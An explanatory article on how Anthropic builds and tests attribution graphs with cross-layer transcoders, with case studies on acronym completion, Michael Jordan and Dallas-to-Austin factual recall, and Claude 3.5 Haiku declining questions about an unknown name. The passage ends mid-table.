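# Attribution graphs of factual recall and acronym completion in Anthropic's 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

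## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to produce one word in response to one prompt. Its nodes are pieces of the model's internal activity, and its edges are numbers showing how strongly one piece increased or decreased another. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published it on March 27, 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to draw and test the graphs, and includes a few short case studies. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to a wider range of behaviors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

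Ameisen and colleagues took most of their examples from a much smaller research model with 18 layers (18L). Anthropic trained 18L only to predict text from a broad corpus (pretraining), while Haiku was also trained to be a chat assistant. The two models are easy to mix up because Michael Jordan appears in both papers. 18L completes a sentence about him, while Haiku answers a question about him, an example used mostly as a contrast to a name Haiku doesn't recognize.

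| Example | Prompt or question | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Acronym | "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", completed with "DAG" | 18L |
| Basketball recall | "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", completed with "basketball" | 18L |
| Two-step recall | "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", completed with "Austin" | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Known and unknown names | Which sport does Michael Jordan play? And Michael Batkin? | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

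The methods paper mostly uses 18L, but Ameisen and colleagues showed graphs from Haiku for two-digit addition because the patterns were clearer than in 18L.

### From neurons to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and outputs one new token at a time. The tokenizer in the acronym example has a special "Caps Lock" token, so "(NDAG" becomes a parenthesis, Caps Lock, "n" and "dag". The output to be explained is therefore, strictly speaking, "dag".

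At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token (its embedding). Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, using many artificial neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one score for each candidate next token.

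It is hard to identify the steps in a model's computation by looking at what each MLP neuron responds to, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron fires for many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. In *circuit-tracer*, the paper on an open-source library for drawing attribution graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add that neurons are often nonzero, which makes it hard to tell when one is really firing.

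Researchers get around this by using features. A feature is a unit, something like an artificial neuron but trained separately, that stays at zero on most inputs and often matches a concept people can name. To label a feature, researchers look at the passages on which it is most active and the tokens whose scores it raises most. One feature in the acronym graph responds to "digital" and related words like "digitize", so they label it "digital". Another is active just before the text "dag" and raises the score of that token most, so they label it "say 'dag'". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Labels can also be wrong. In the addition study, where they could check a feature against every two-digit problem, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when relying on text examples alone. For example, they had labeled a feature for "a number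 ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as a feature for the sum.

### The cross-layer transcoder

The features come from a transcoder, which takes the input to an MLP and predicts its output, so the features stand in for the MLP's computation. A sparse autoencoder, which is related and better known, instead reconstructs a model's activity at one location. Its features show what is present there but reveal little about how the model computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits through MLP layers. The Anthropic method is essentially an extension of that work.

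The main change is in the word "cross-layer". In a per-layer transcoder, a feature writes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activations of the features at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

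where the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds, for each feature, the direction that the feature looks for. JumpReLU is a threshold: an input below it becomes zero, and an input above it passes through unchanged. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP's true output $y^{\ell}$ by adding up contributions from the features at this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

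Each feature therefore has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. 18L has seventeen MLPs, because layer 0 has none. A feature at layer 3 has fifteen decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 17.

Training adjusts all the layers' encoders and decoders jointly to minimize the sum of two losses. One is the squared reconstruction error, and the other is a penalty on activity:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

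Here $i$ runs over the features in a layer, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises quickly from zero and then flattens out at one. Strongly active features therefore add nearly the same penalty as moderately active ones, which favors a few strongly active features over many weakly active ones. The formula includes the decoder's length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to compensate.

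The two losses reward the CLT for matching the original MLPs' outputs with few features, but not for computing those outputs in the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Because the CLT may compute them differently, everything in a graph remains a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model.

The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features across all layers. Anthropic trained it on about 3 billion tokens of pretraining text alone, and an average of 88 features are active per token. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers. Anthropic trained it on about 16 billion tokens of mixed pretraining and finetuning data, and an average of 235 features are active per token.

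Writing across layers shortens the paths in an attribution graph. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so early information fades in relative terms unless later layers keep boosting it. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each boost. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, where the CLT had only features in layer 1. For one analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

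Shorter paths are much easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the original model takes. In the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other up through the layers. The CLT graph shows none of this, so if the original model does work that way, the CLT has replaced a real process with a shortcut. CLTs also need more decoder parameters than per-layer transcoders, by a factor of roughly half the number of layers in the model (about nine for an 18-layer model). Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take some 3,800 hours on an H100 chip. They expect useful results from per-layer transcoders too, and most of the steps below work the same with either.

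### Making an exact copy for one prompt

A trained cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is used to turn the original model into a replacement model. At each MLP, the CLT computes features from the MLP's input, and its reconstruction replaces the MLP's output. Attention runs normally.

Small reconstruction errors compound across layers. The features at layer 5 read a residual stream already distorted by four layers of imperfect reconstruction, and the CLT was not trained on inputs like that. With the best CLT for 18L, the replacement model's top next token matches the original's on about half of a set of test prompts. That is a respectable score for a substitute, but it makes the replacement model a poor basis for explaining what the original did on any given prompt.

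So for each prompt the researchers build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model once on the prompt, record its activity, and then make these changes:

1. CLT features take the place of the MLPs, as before.
2. The attention patterns, and the denominators that the model uses to rescale the residual stream (normalization), stay fixed at the values recorded from the original run.
3. At every layer and token position, they add back an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

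The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and logits on that prompt. This doesn't show that the CLT is accurate, because the error terms absorb whatever it got wrong. Even a terrible CLT would match exactly, but with very large error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The match also doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness, their term for whether the local replacement model *responds to changes* as the original does.

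Freezing makes one feature's direct effect on another's input linear. An ordinary transformer has nonlinear steps in its MLPs, in the computation of attention patterns and in normalization, so there is no single correct measure of how much one feature contributed to another. In the local replacement model, features bypass the MLPs, and the attention patterns and normalization factors are constants. The path from one feature's decoder to another's encoder therefore consists only of addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, and doubling the source's activation doubles its contribution to the target's input. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold.

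*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which applies the same procedure to the open Qwen-3 models using per-layer transcoders, describes the resulting effects as exact, given the frozen quantities. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph includes information that attention carried from one position to another, but not why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues discuss where the difficulty of the original nonlinear problem may have gone. Some of it becomes multi-step paths in the graph, which people can follow, and some remains in the frozen attention patterns, a known gap. A worse possibility is that the CLT has learned a linear shortcut that usually produces the right output through the wrong mechanism.

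### Nodes and edges

The graph for a prompt has four kinds of node:

- **Output nodes** are candidate next tokens. The method includes enough of them to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten, and in the published case studies fewer than three were enough.
- **Feature nodes** are active features, each at a particular token position. The same feature active on two tokens makes two nodes.
- **Embedding nodes** are the tokens of the prompt.
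- **Error nodes** are the error terms from the previous step. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection, meaning how much the target's input rises for each unit of source activation. The weight sums over every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether it stays in the residual stream or passes through attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer). An edge lumps all these routes together, so it can't tell a reader which head did the carrying.

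A program computes the edges into a target by propagating the target's encoder vector backward through the frozen model, then multiplying the result by each source's decoder vectors and activation. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target. Hanna and Ameisen report that building a graph limited to the 7,500 most influential features takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

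Because everything is linear, a feature's input before its threshold is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Here is an invented example, with made-up features and numbers. Suppose a model is completing "The night sky is", and a feature for "say a color" has these inputs:

| Source (invented) | Activation $a$ | Weight $w$ | Edge $A = a \times w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sky" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
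| "is" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "night" feature | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |

The edges add up to 2.3. If the threshold of the "say a color" feature is 1.5, the feature is active at 2.3. If the activation of "sky" is halved and nothing else changes, its edge drops to 1.0 and the total drops to 1.3. The input changes in proportion to the activation of "sky", but the output drops abruptly to zero because the total is now below the threshold. These edges apply only to this prompt. On another prompt, "sky" would have a different activation and attention would carry it differently, so the same pair of features would have a different edge or none.

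### Pruning

With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Most of them have little effect on the output, and pruning is meant to keep the ones that matter.

Direct edges to the output are not a good enough guide, since a feature can matter a great deal by way of other features. The method therefore scores *indirect* influence. It takes the absolute value of every edge and divides the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $A$ (Ameisen and colleagues reuse the letter, though these are now shares of a total and no longer the raw edges). The entries of $A$ give the strength of one-step paths, the entries of $A^2$ give two-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

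$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can go around in a circle. A node's score is its entry in $B$ for the output nodes, averaged by how probable each output token is.

In the invented example, the absolute values of the edges total 3.5, so "sky" supplies 2.0/3.5, or 57%, of the input to "say a color". If "say a color" supplies half of the input to the output "dark", the path from "sky" through it has a strength of about 0.29. The "night" feature and "is" each get a share of 17%, even though one pushes the color feature down and the other pushes it up, because taking absolute values removes the sign. A high influence score therefore means that a node is heavily involved, but only the raw edges show the direction of its effect.

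The algorithm ranks the nodes and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. It then recomputes the scores on what remains, ranks each edge by its share multiplied by the score of the node it points to, and keeps the top edges that account for about 98% of the influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to get graphs of a manageable size, and call the choice arbitrary. For another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the default 80% node threshold leaves 55 nodes, and a 95% threshold leaves 236.

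In an extra step for the Haiku graphs, Lindsey and colleagues tagged nodes of interest so that they would be kept, then pruned the graphs further for readability. Human judgment therefore partly determined which nodes appear in the published Haiku graphs.

### Supernodes

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many of the nodes look like near-duplicates. In the acronym graph, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for completing the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode. Supernodes are the labeled boxes in the simplified diagrams.

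The duplication arises partly because the CLT splits concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. The most general one they show was active on six, and it came from a CLT with only 300,000 features. In the largest CLT, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. A larger CLT captures more of the model's computation but also splits concepts further, which increases the need for grouping.

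Researchers group the nodes manually because there is no fixed rule for doing so. The members of a supernode sometimes respond to similar text, sometimes promote similar tokens, and sometimes have similar edges, depending on the claim the researcher wants to illustrate. Ideally, the members promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. The "digital" features belong together on a prompt about initials, but they might need to be kept apart on a prompt about wristwatches. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but no single method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the labor. In Hanna and colleagues' library, users pin and group nodes by hand.

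The boxes are a researcher's interpretation of what the algorithm found. The diagrams also leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that indicate only that the input is a math problem. A researcher with a result in mind could draw the boxes to fit it. Lindsey and colleagues took one sensible precaution against this: they settled the labels and groups for Haiku before measuring the effects of suppressing each group in the original model.

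## The acronym and basketball graphs in the 18-layer model

The National Digital Analytics Group is fictional, so its acronym was presumably not in 18L's training data, and the model has to derive it from the words. It also has to produce all three missing letters at once, because "dag" is a single token. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this token has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

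The path from "Digital" begins with features that respond to that word. Attention heads carry information from these features to the end of the prompt, where MLPs amplify it and features labeled "say D_" become active. The underscore stands for any letter. "Analytics" activates a "say _A" feature in the same way, and "Group" has a similar path for its G. Other features combine the letters. "Say DA_" covers the first two, and "say DAG" promotes the complete token. The "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features are all in layer 13 or later.

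Besides getting the letters right, 18L has to produce an acronym rather than other text and account for the N already in the prompt. The graph contains features for being in an acronym and for being at an N that starts one, and both groups have positive edges to the output.

Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output. Along these edges, attention heads carry a word's information to the final position without going through any later MLP features.

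### "Michael Jordan plays the sport of"

18L completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 65% probability. The graph has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and activates "sport" and "say a sport" features, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at Jordan's name and activates features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower the score of "football". This second path determines which sport the model names.

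Some groups have direct edges to the output here too. "Michael Jordan" and "sport/game of" both promote "basketball" through attention heads alone, and the graph has no intermediate step for that part of the effect.

The supernode for Jordan's name includes features sensitive to "Michael", a layer-1 feature that already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features, one of which is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues include such features as long as they share something relevant to the prompt. That is reasonable, since a feature can contribute to this answer whatever else it responds to, but it would be a mistake to treat the supernode as the model's concept of Michael Jordan. The researchers write that a complex set of mechanisms seems to assemble the information about him at the "Jordan" token,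 and the graph doesn't separate these mechanisms.

### Constrained patching

To test both graphs, the researchers change features in the original 18L and watch what happens to later features and to the output.

CLT features are awkward to intervene on because they write to many layers. Adding a feature's decoder vectors to the residual stream at every layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and some of the layer 3 activity in the original model results from the layer 2 activity. Changing layer 2 would then already change layer 3, and the direct change to layer 3 would add to that effect.

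Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers and a factor $M$, and multiply the feature's activation by $M$. This gives a new MLP output for each layer $\ell$ in the range:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a\, W_{dec}^{\ell}$$

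3. They run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these new values. Later MLPs respond freely, while attention patterns stay as recorded.

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the recorded MLP output, $a$ is the feature's original activation and $W_{dec}^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer. Setting $M = 0$ removes the feature's contribution. The acronym tests use $M = -1$, which reverses the contribution, a change twice as large as removing it. The researchers used negative factors because setting features to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, and they describe their choice of factors as somewhat ad hoc.

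The drawback is that the MLPs inside the range can't respond. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, the activation of a feature in layer 3 may change, but its contributions to layers 4 and 5 stay the same. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features within the range. This captures the further effects, but errors accumulate each time the CLT encodes and decodes the activity again, so the method tests any one edge less precisely.

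Constrained patching also makes some of the graph's predictions very hard to disprove. Suppose feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the score of a token. Suppressing A will reduce B almost by construction, because the test uses the same decoder and encoder vectors, and the same frozen attention, that produced the edge from A to B. If the patching range ends at the layer where B reads its input, B is certain to fall. In practice, the test can fail only at C and at the output, where the original model's MLPs have to behave as the graph predicts.

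### Results of the interventions

In the acronym test, suppressing the features for each word reduced the matching first-letter features, which was close to guaranteed. More interestingly, "say DA_" fell when the researchers suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as it should if it combines a D with an A. To the extent that these effects ran through "say D_" and "say _A", they depended on how 18L's own MLPs reacted.

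Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at −1 had only a minor effect on the score of "dag", and "say _A" needed a factor of −5 before an effect appeared. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the "say _A" group has a single feature, while "say D_" has six, and that "say _A" influences the output through "say DA_". This explanation is plausible. However, a CLT feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so a factor of −5 pushes it far outside its normal range. An effect at that strength is evidence that the feature pushes the output in the predicted direction, but much weaker evidence that the feature matters a lot when the model runs undisturbed.

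The researchers also used the graph to predict where suppressing "Analytics" should work best. They started the patching range at layer 1, varied the layer where it ended, and used a large steering factor. Since "Analytics" acts mostly through features in layer 13 and later, the effect should level off before layer 13 and then shrink toward the last layer. It shrinks because constrained patching fixes the contributions of the "say" features once the range covers them, so they can't pass the change on. The sweep therefore tests the indirect path, because fixing the later MLPs would not reduce the effect of "Analytics" if it acted only through direct edges.

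For the basketball prompt, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the score of "basketball" and a comparatively small effect on the other group. The researchers take this as confirmation that the two paths run in parallel. Only suppressing the Jordan group tests this, since it could have disrupted the sport features but mostly didn't. Changing features on "sport" can't affect features on "Jordan", because Jordan's name comes earlier in the prompt and each position reads only from itself and earlier ones.

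Suppressing an intermediate group labeled "basketball discussion" also greatly reduced the output's score. Some drop was likely, since the basketball features have positive edges to that score, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the recall goes through these features and not only through the direct edges from Jordan's name.

However, these tests are weakest at measuring the size of effects. For each acronym supernode, the researchers tried different ranges of layers and reported the one that suppressed the output most, so the reported effects will look stronger than typical ones. They typically did the same in their other case studies. They also changed whole groups of features at once, so we can't tell from the Jordan test whether the "synergy" feature contributed anything. In principle, the graph predicts the effect of every feature at every layer on every later feature. Ameisen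 and colleagues call their validation "very coarse", although in a separate check on 20 prompts they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and measured effects of single features. The case studies support the overall layout of the two diagrams much better than they support any particular edge.

### Why "National" is almost missing

"National" has minimal influence on the output in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesize that the word mainly affects attention patterns. It might help the final position find the words whose letters come next. Alternatively, 18L may ignore "National" because its N is already in the prompt.

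The graph and the interventions both hold attention fixed, so neither can settle this. If a researcher suppressed "National" with constrained patching, the final position would still attend to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" exactly as before, even if that attention depended on "National" in the original model.

The graphs leave out each attention head's QK circuit, which determines the positions the head reads from. It does this by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position.

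For some prompts, this omission removes the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has edges from "Sally" on the earlier token to "Sally" in the output, but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B next to the right option, but doesn't show how the model determined which option was right. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". They focused on case studies where attention isn't central, so the acronym and basketball graphs are not a random sample of the method's results.

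### Acronyms in GPT-2

An earlier study, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), concentrated on the part that the 18L graph leaves out. It tested GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on 800 prompts with nonsense titles such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper". The titles were chosen so that every capital letter was its own token in both the title and the acronym, and GPT-2 had to produce the three letters one at a time.

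Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different third word, and copied one component's activity from that run into a normal run. If this reduced the correct letter's lead over the other letters, the component mattered for the task.

Eight of the 144 heads account for most of the model's performance. Four of them, which the researchers named letter mover heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the capital letter of the next word and copy it. The other four help pass along information about the previous word. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the heads outside these eight with their averages over the dataset, performance improved slightly.

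The letter mover heads find the right word partly by using the letters that GPT-2 has already written. Corrupting the previous acronym letter hurt performance considerably, more than corrupting the previous words did. For the first letter, there are no earlier letters to use, and the heads seem to rely on position. This positional information appears to come from how strongly each token attends to the start of the text, which generally weakens further along. Swapping this signal between the first and third words, along with their position codes, changed the average prediction from the first letter to the third.

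This makes the hypothesis about "National" more believable. If GPT-2's heads use the last letter written to find where to attend next, 18L could similarly match the N in its prompt to "National" and then attend to the words after it. But this is an analogy between two models, and the acronym interventions on 18L couldn't test it.

The two studies' findings about MLPs seem to conflict. García-Carrasco and colleagues patched GPT-2's MLPs and found that they weren't relevant, while the 18L graph consists mostly of MLP features. Differences in the task could explain much of this. GPT-2 received each capital letter as a separate token and only had to copy it. 18L had to identify the first letter of "Digital", then fit three letters into one token, which seems much more likely to require MLPs. The choice of method also matters, because a graph built from transcoder features describes the MLPs'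 share of a computation in detail, however small or large that share is.

### Adding attention to the graphs

Anthropic published a partial fix in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes for each pair of positions before turning the scores into an attention pattern. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position doing the reading and $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position it might read from, the score is

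$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head, and $a$ and $v$ are the activations and vectors of the features at the two positions. Each term in the sum measures how much one *pair* of features raised or lowered the score. A researcher can sort the pairs by size and read off why the head favored that position.

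The analysis also needs to identify which heads carried a given edge. This is hard to compute with transcoders because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the exact prompt under study.

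They returned to "Aunt Sally" in Haiku and found heads that attend to names, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They then scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only as an input to the attention scores of a selected 3–10% of heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads responds when the color and the fruit match, and another responds when they clash. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's color first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads' attention scores was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18+5=23. The original graphs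 would not have shown this mechanism, because the difference between the two answers lies largely in which heads carry the information.

The method still has gaps. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation must include why the head did *not* read from other positions, which researchers currently have to investigate by hand. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes hid how the features marking the correct answer arose. None of the case studies involves an acronym, so the question about "National" remains open.

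A second approach replaces the attention layers, much as transcoders replace MLPs. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that, as with neurons, one attention head does several unrelated jobs and one job can be spread over several heads. Their replacement, Lorsa, uses many small heads that each write in a single direction. For Pythia-160M, an open model with 12 heads per layer, they trained about 6,000 Lorsa heads per layer, of which 64 are active on any token. One is an "Acronym Head" that attends to the parenthesis and the text before it to predict the abbreviation, and several others specialize in abbreviations. The GPT-2 circuit should be read with some caution because it treats whole heads as its basic parts, while about a quarter of the units Lorsa learned were spread across more than one original head.

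Researchers can also retrain the model to make its attention easier to follow, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does with GPT-2. Across ten attribution graphs, 90% of the attention behind the edges came from 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. The graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may solve a task differently from the original.

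In February 2026, OpenMOSS, the team of He and Wang, combined Lorsa with transcoders to make what it calls Complete Replacement Models, according to the release notes for its *Llamascopium* software package. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the public website Neuronpedia could generate attribution graphs based on these models for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The graphs have separate nodes for attention, and clicking on one shows the pairs of features that made it read from a particular position. A researcher could use them to look directly for the role of "National" in Qwen3-1.7B, but not in 18L.

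## Factual recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, whereas the basketball prompt in 18L requires only one. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that the model both identifies the state first and uses a direct association between the two cities learned during training.

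### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph, Dallas features and, to a lesser extent, features for the word "state" activate a group of Texas features. In parallel, features for "capital" activate a group labeled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the score of "Austin", partly through direct edges to the output and partly through a third group, "say Austin". Another edge connects the Dallas features to "say Austin" without passing through the Texas features.

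As with the 18L supernodes, the grouping suits only this prompt. The features in the Texas group respond to particular Texas topics, such as the state's law and government, and one "say Austin" feature is active on text about landmarks in central Texas. A late-layer feature also becomes active just before "Austin" and lowers that word's score. Lindsey and colleagues often see features like this and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

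To test the graph, the researchers suppressed each group in turn at −2×, a change three times as large as removing the group's contribution.

| Group suppressed | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 98% |
| Dallas | "Albany" 34%, "Sacramento" 33% |
| "capital" | "Texas" 66% |
| "say a capital" | "Texas" 76% |
| Texas | Nothing above 11%; "Austin" 6% |
| "state" | "Austin" 91% |

Suppressing the Dallas features turned off the Texas features, but "say a capital" stayed at 88% of its normal level and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When "capital" or "say a capital" was suppressed, Haiku still produced the right state but no longer its capital. One path therefore seems to supply the state, and the other the instruction to name a capital. Lindsey and colleagues give more weight to these changes in output than to changes in later features, because constrained patching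 guarantees some of the latter.

In the Texas row's test, the Dallas features remained fully active, so the shortcut, the direct edge to "say Austin", was still available. "Austin" nevertheless fell to 6%, so the shortcut couldn't produce the answer against that much opposition. But a factor of −2 pushes the model away from Texas, so we can't tell from this test how often Haiku would still say "Austin" if the Texas features were merely absent.

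### Swapping Texas for other places

Suppressing a group can change an answer in many ways, including by simply disrupting the model. A swap is a more demanding test because it has to produce one particular new word. The researchers built a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching circuit that runs through California to "Sacramento". They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features at −2× and injected the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". They did the same with features from four other prompts:

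| Features injected | City in the source prompt | Strength | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | +2× | "Sacramento" 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | +2× | "Atlanta" 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | +8× | "Victoria" 92% |
| China | Shanghai | +8× | "Beijing" 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | +8× | "Constantinople" 93% |

The California swap is the best known of these but not the most convincing, since "Sacramento" was already one of Haiku's top two answers when the researchers suppressed Dallas. The swap that produced "Atlanta" is more convincing because "Atlanta" wasn't among the top answers in any of the suppression tests and needed only a +2× injection.

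Swapping in the places that aren't US states took four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places' features may fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. That seems right, since the prompt is about a "state". At that strength, the last three swaps ran well outside the features' normal range, so they show that the circuit *can* accept a province or an empire, but not that it does so easily.

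Together, the tests are good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate Texas step on this prompt, but they don't establish that it answers two-step questions this way in general. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier research found explicit two-step recall in some cases and not in others. The graph also shows little about how the model carries out each step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas.

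### Recalling or declining

Haiku can also decline to answer a factual question. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". They treat Batkin as an unknown person, so this is a guess, and pretraining rewards plausible guesses. When they asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays and told Haiku to answer in one word, it replied with an apology and wrote that it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

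The graph for the first word of that apology has two competing paths. Features related to sports push Haiku to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly to decline. The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active on nearly any chat prompt, which suggests that declining is the default. They also get input from a group of "unknown name" features, which are activated by the tokens of Batkin's name and a general "first names" feature. The "unknown name" label is inferred from the graph. Based on their text examples alone, these features would look like features for last names.

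For Michael Jordan, the researchers traced the graph back from the "can't answer" features instead of from the output, to find what inhibited them. The inhibition came from features for Jordan and from a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features that the Jordan features activate. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups were at most 10% as active on this question as on the Batkin question. The "known answer" group was 28% as active on the Batkin question as on the Jordan question, so the difference between the two names is one of degree.

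When the default of declining to answer is suppressed, two paths support "basketball". One is specific to basketball and depends on the Jordan features. The other is a general "say a sport" path triggered by the word "sport". 18L has similar paths, but its graph shows no equivalent decision about whether to answer.

The researchers then pushed each group in both directions:

| Group changed | Batkin question | Jordan question |
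|---|---|---|
| None | Declines, 99.7% | "Basketball" 99.9% |
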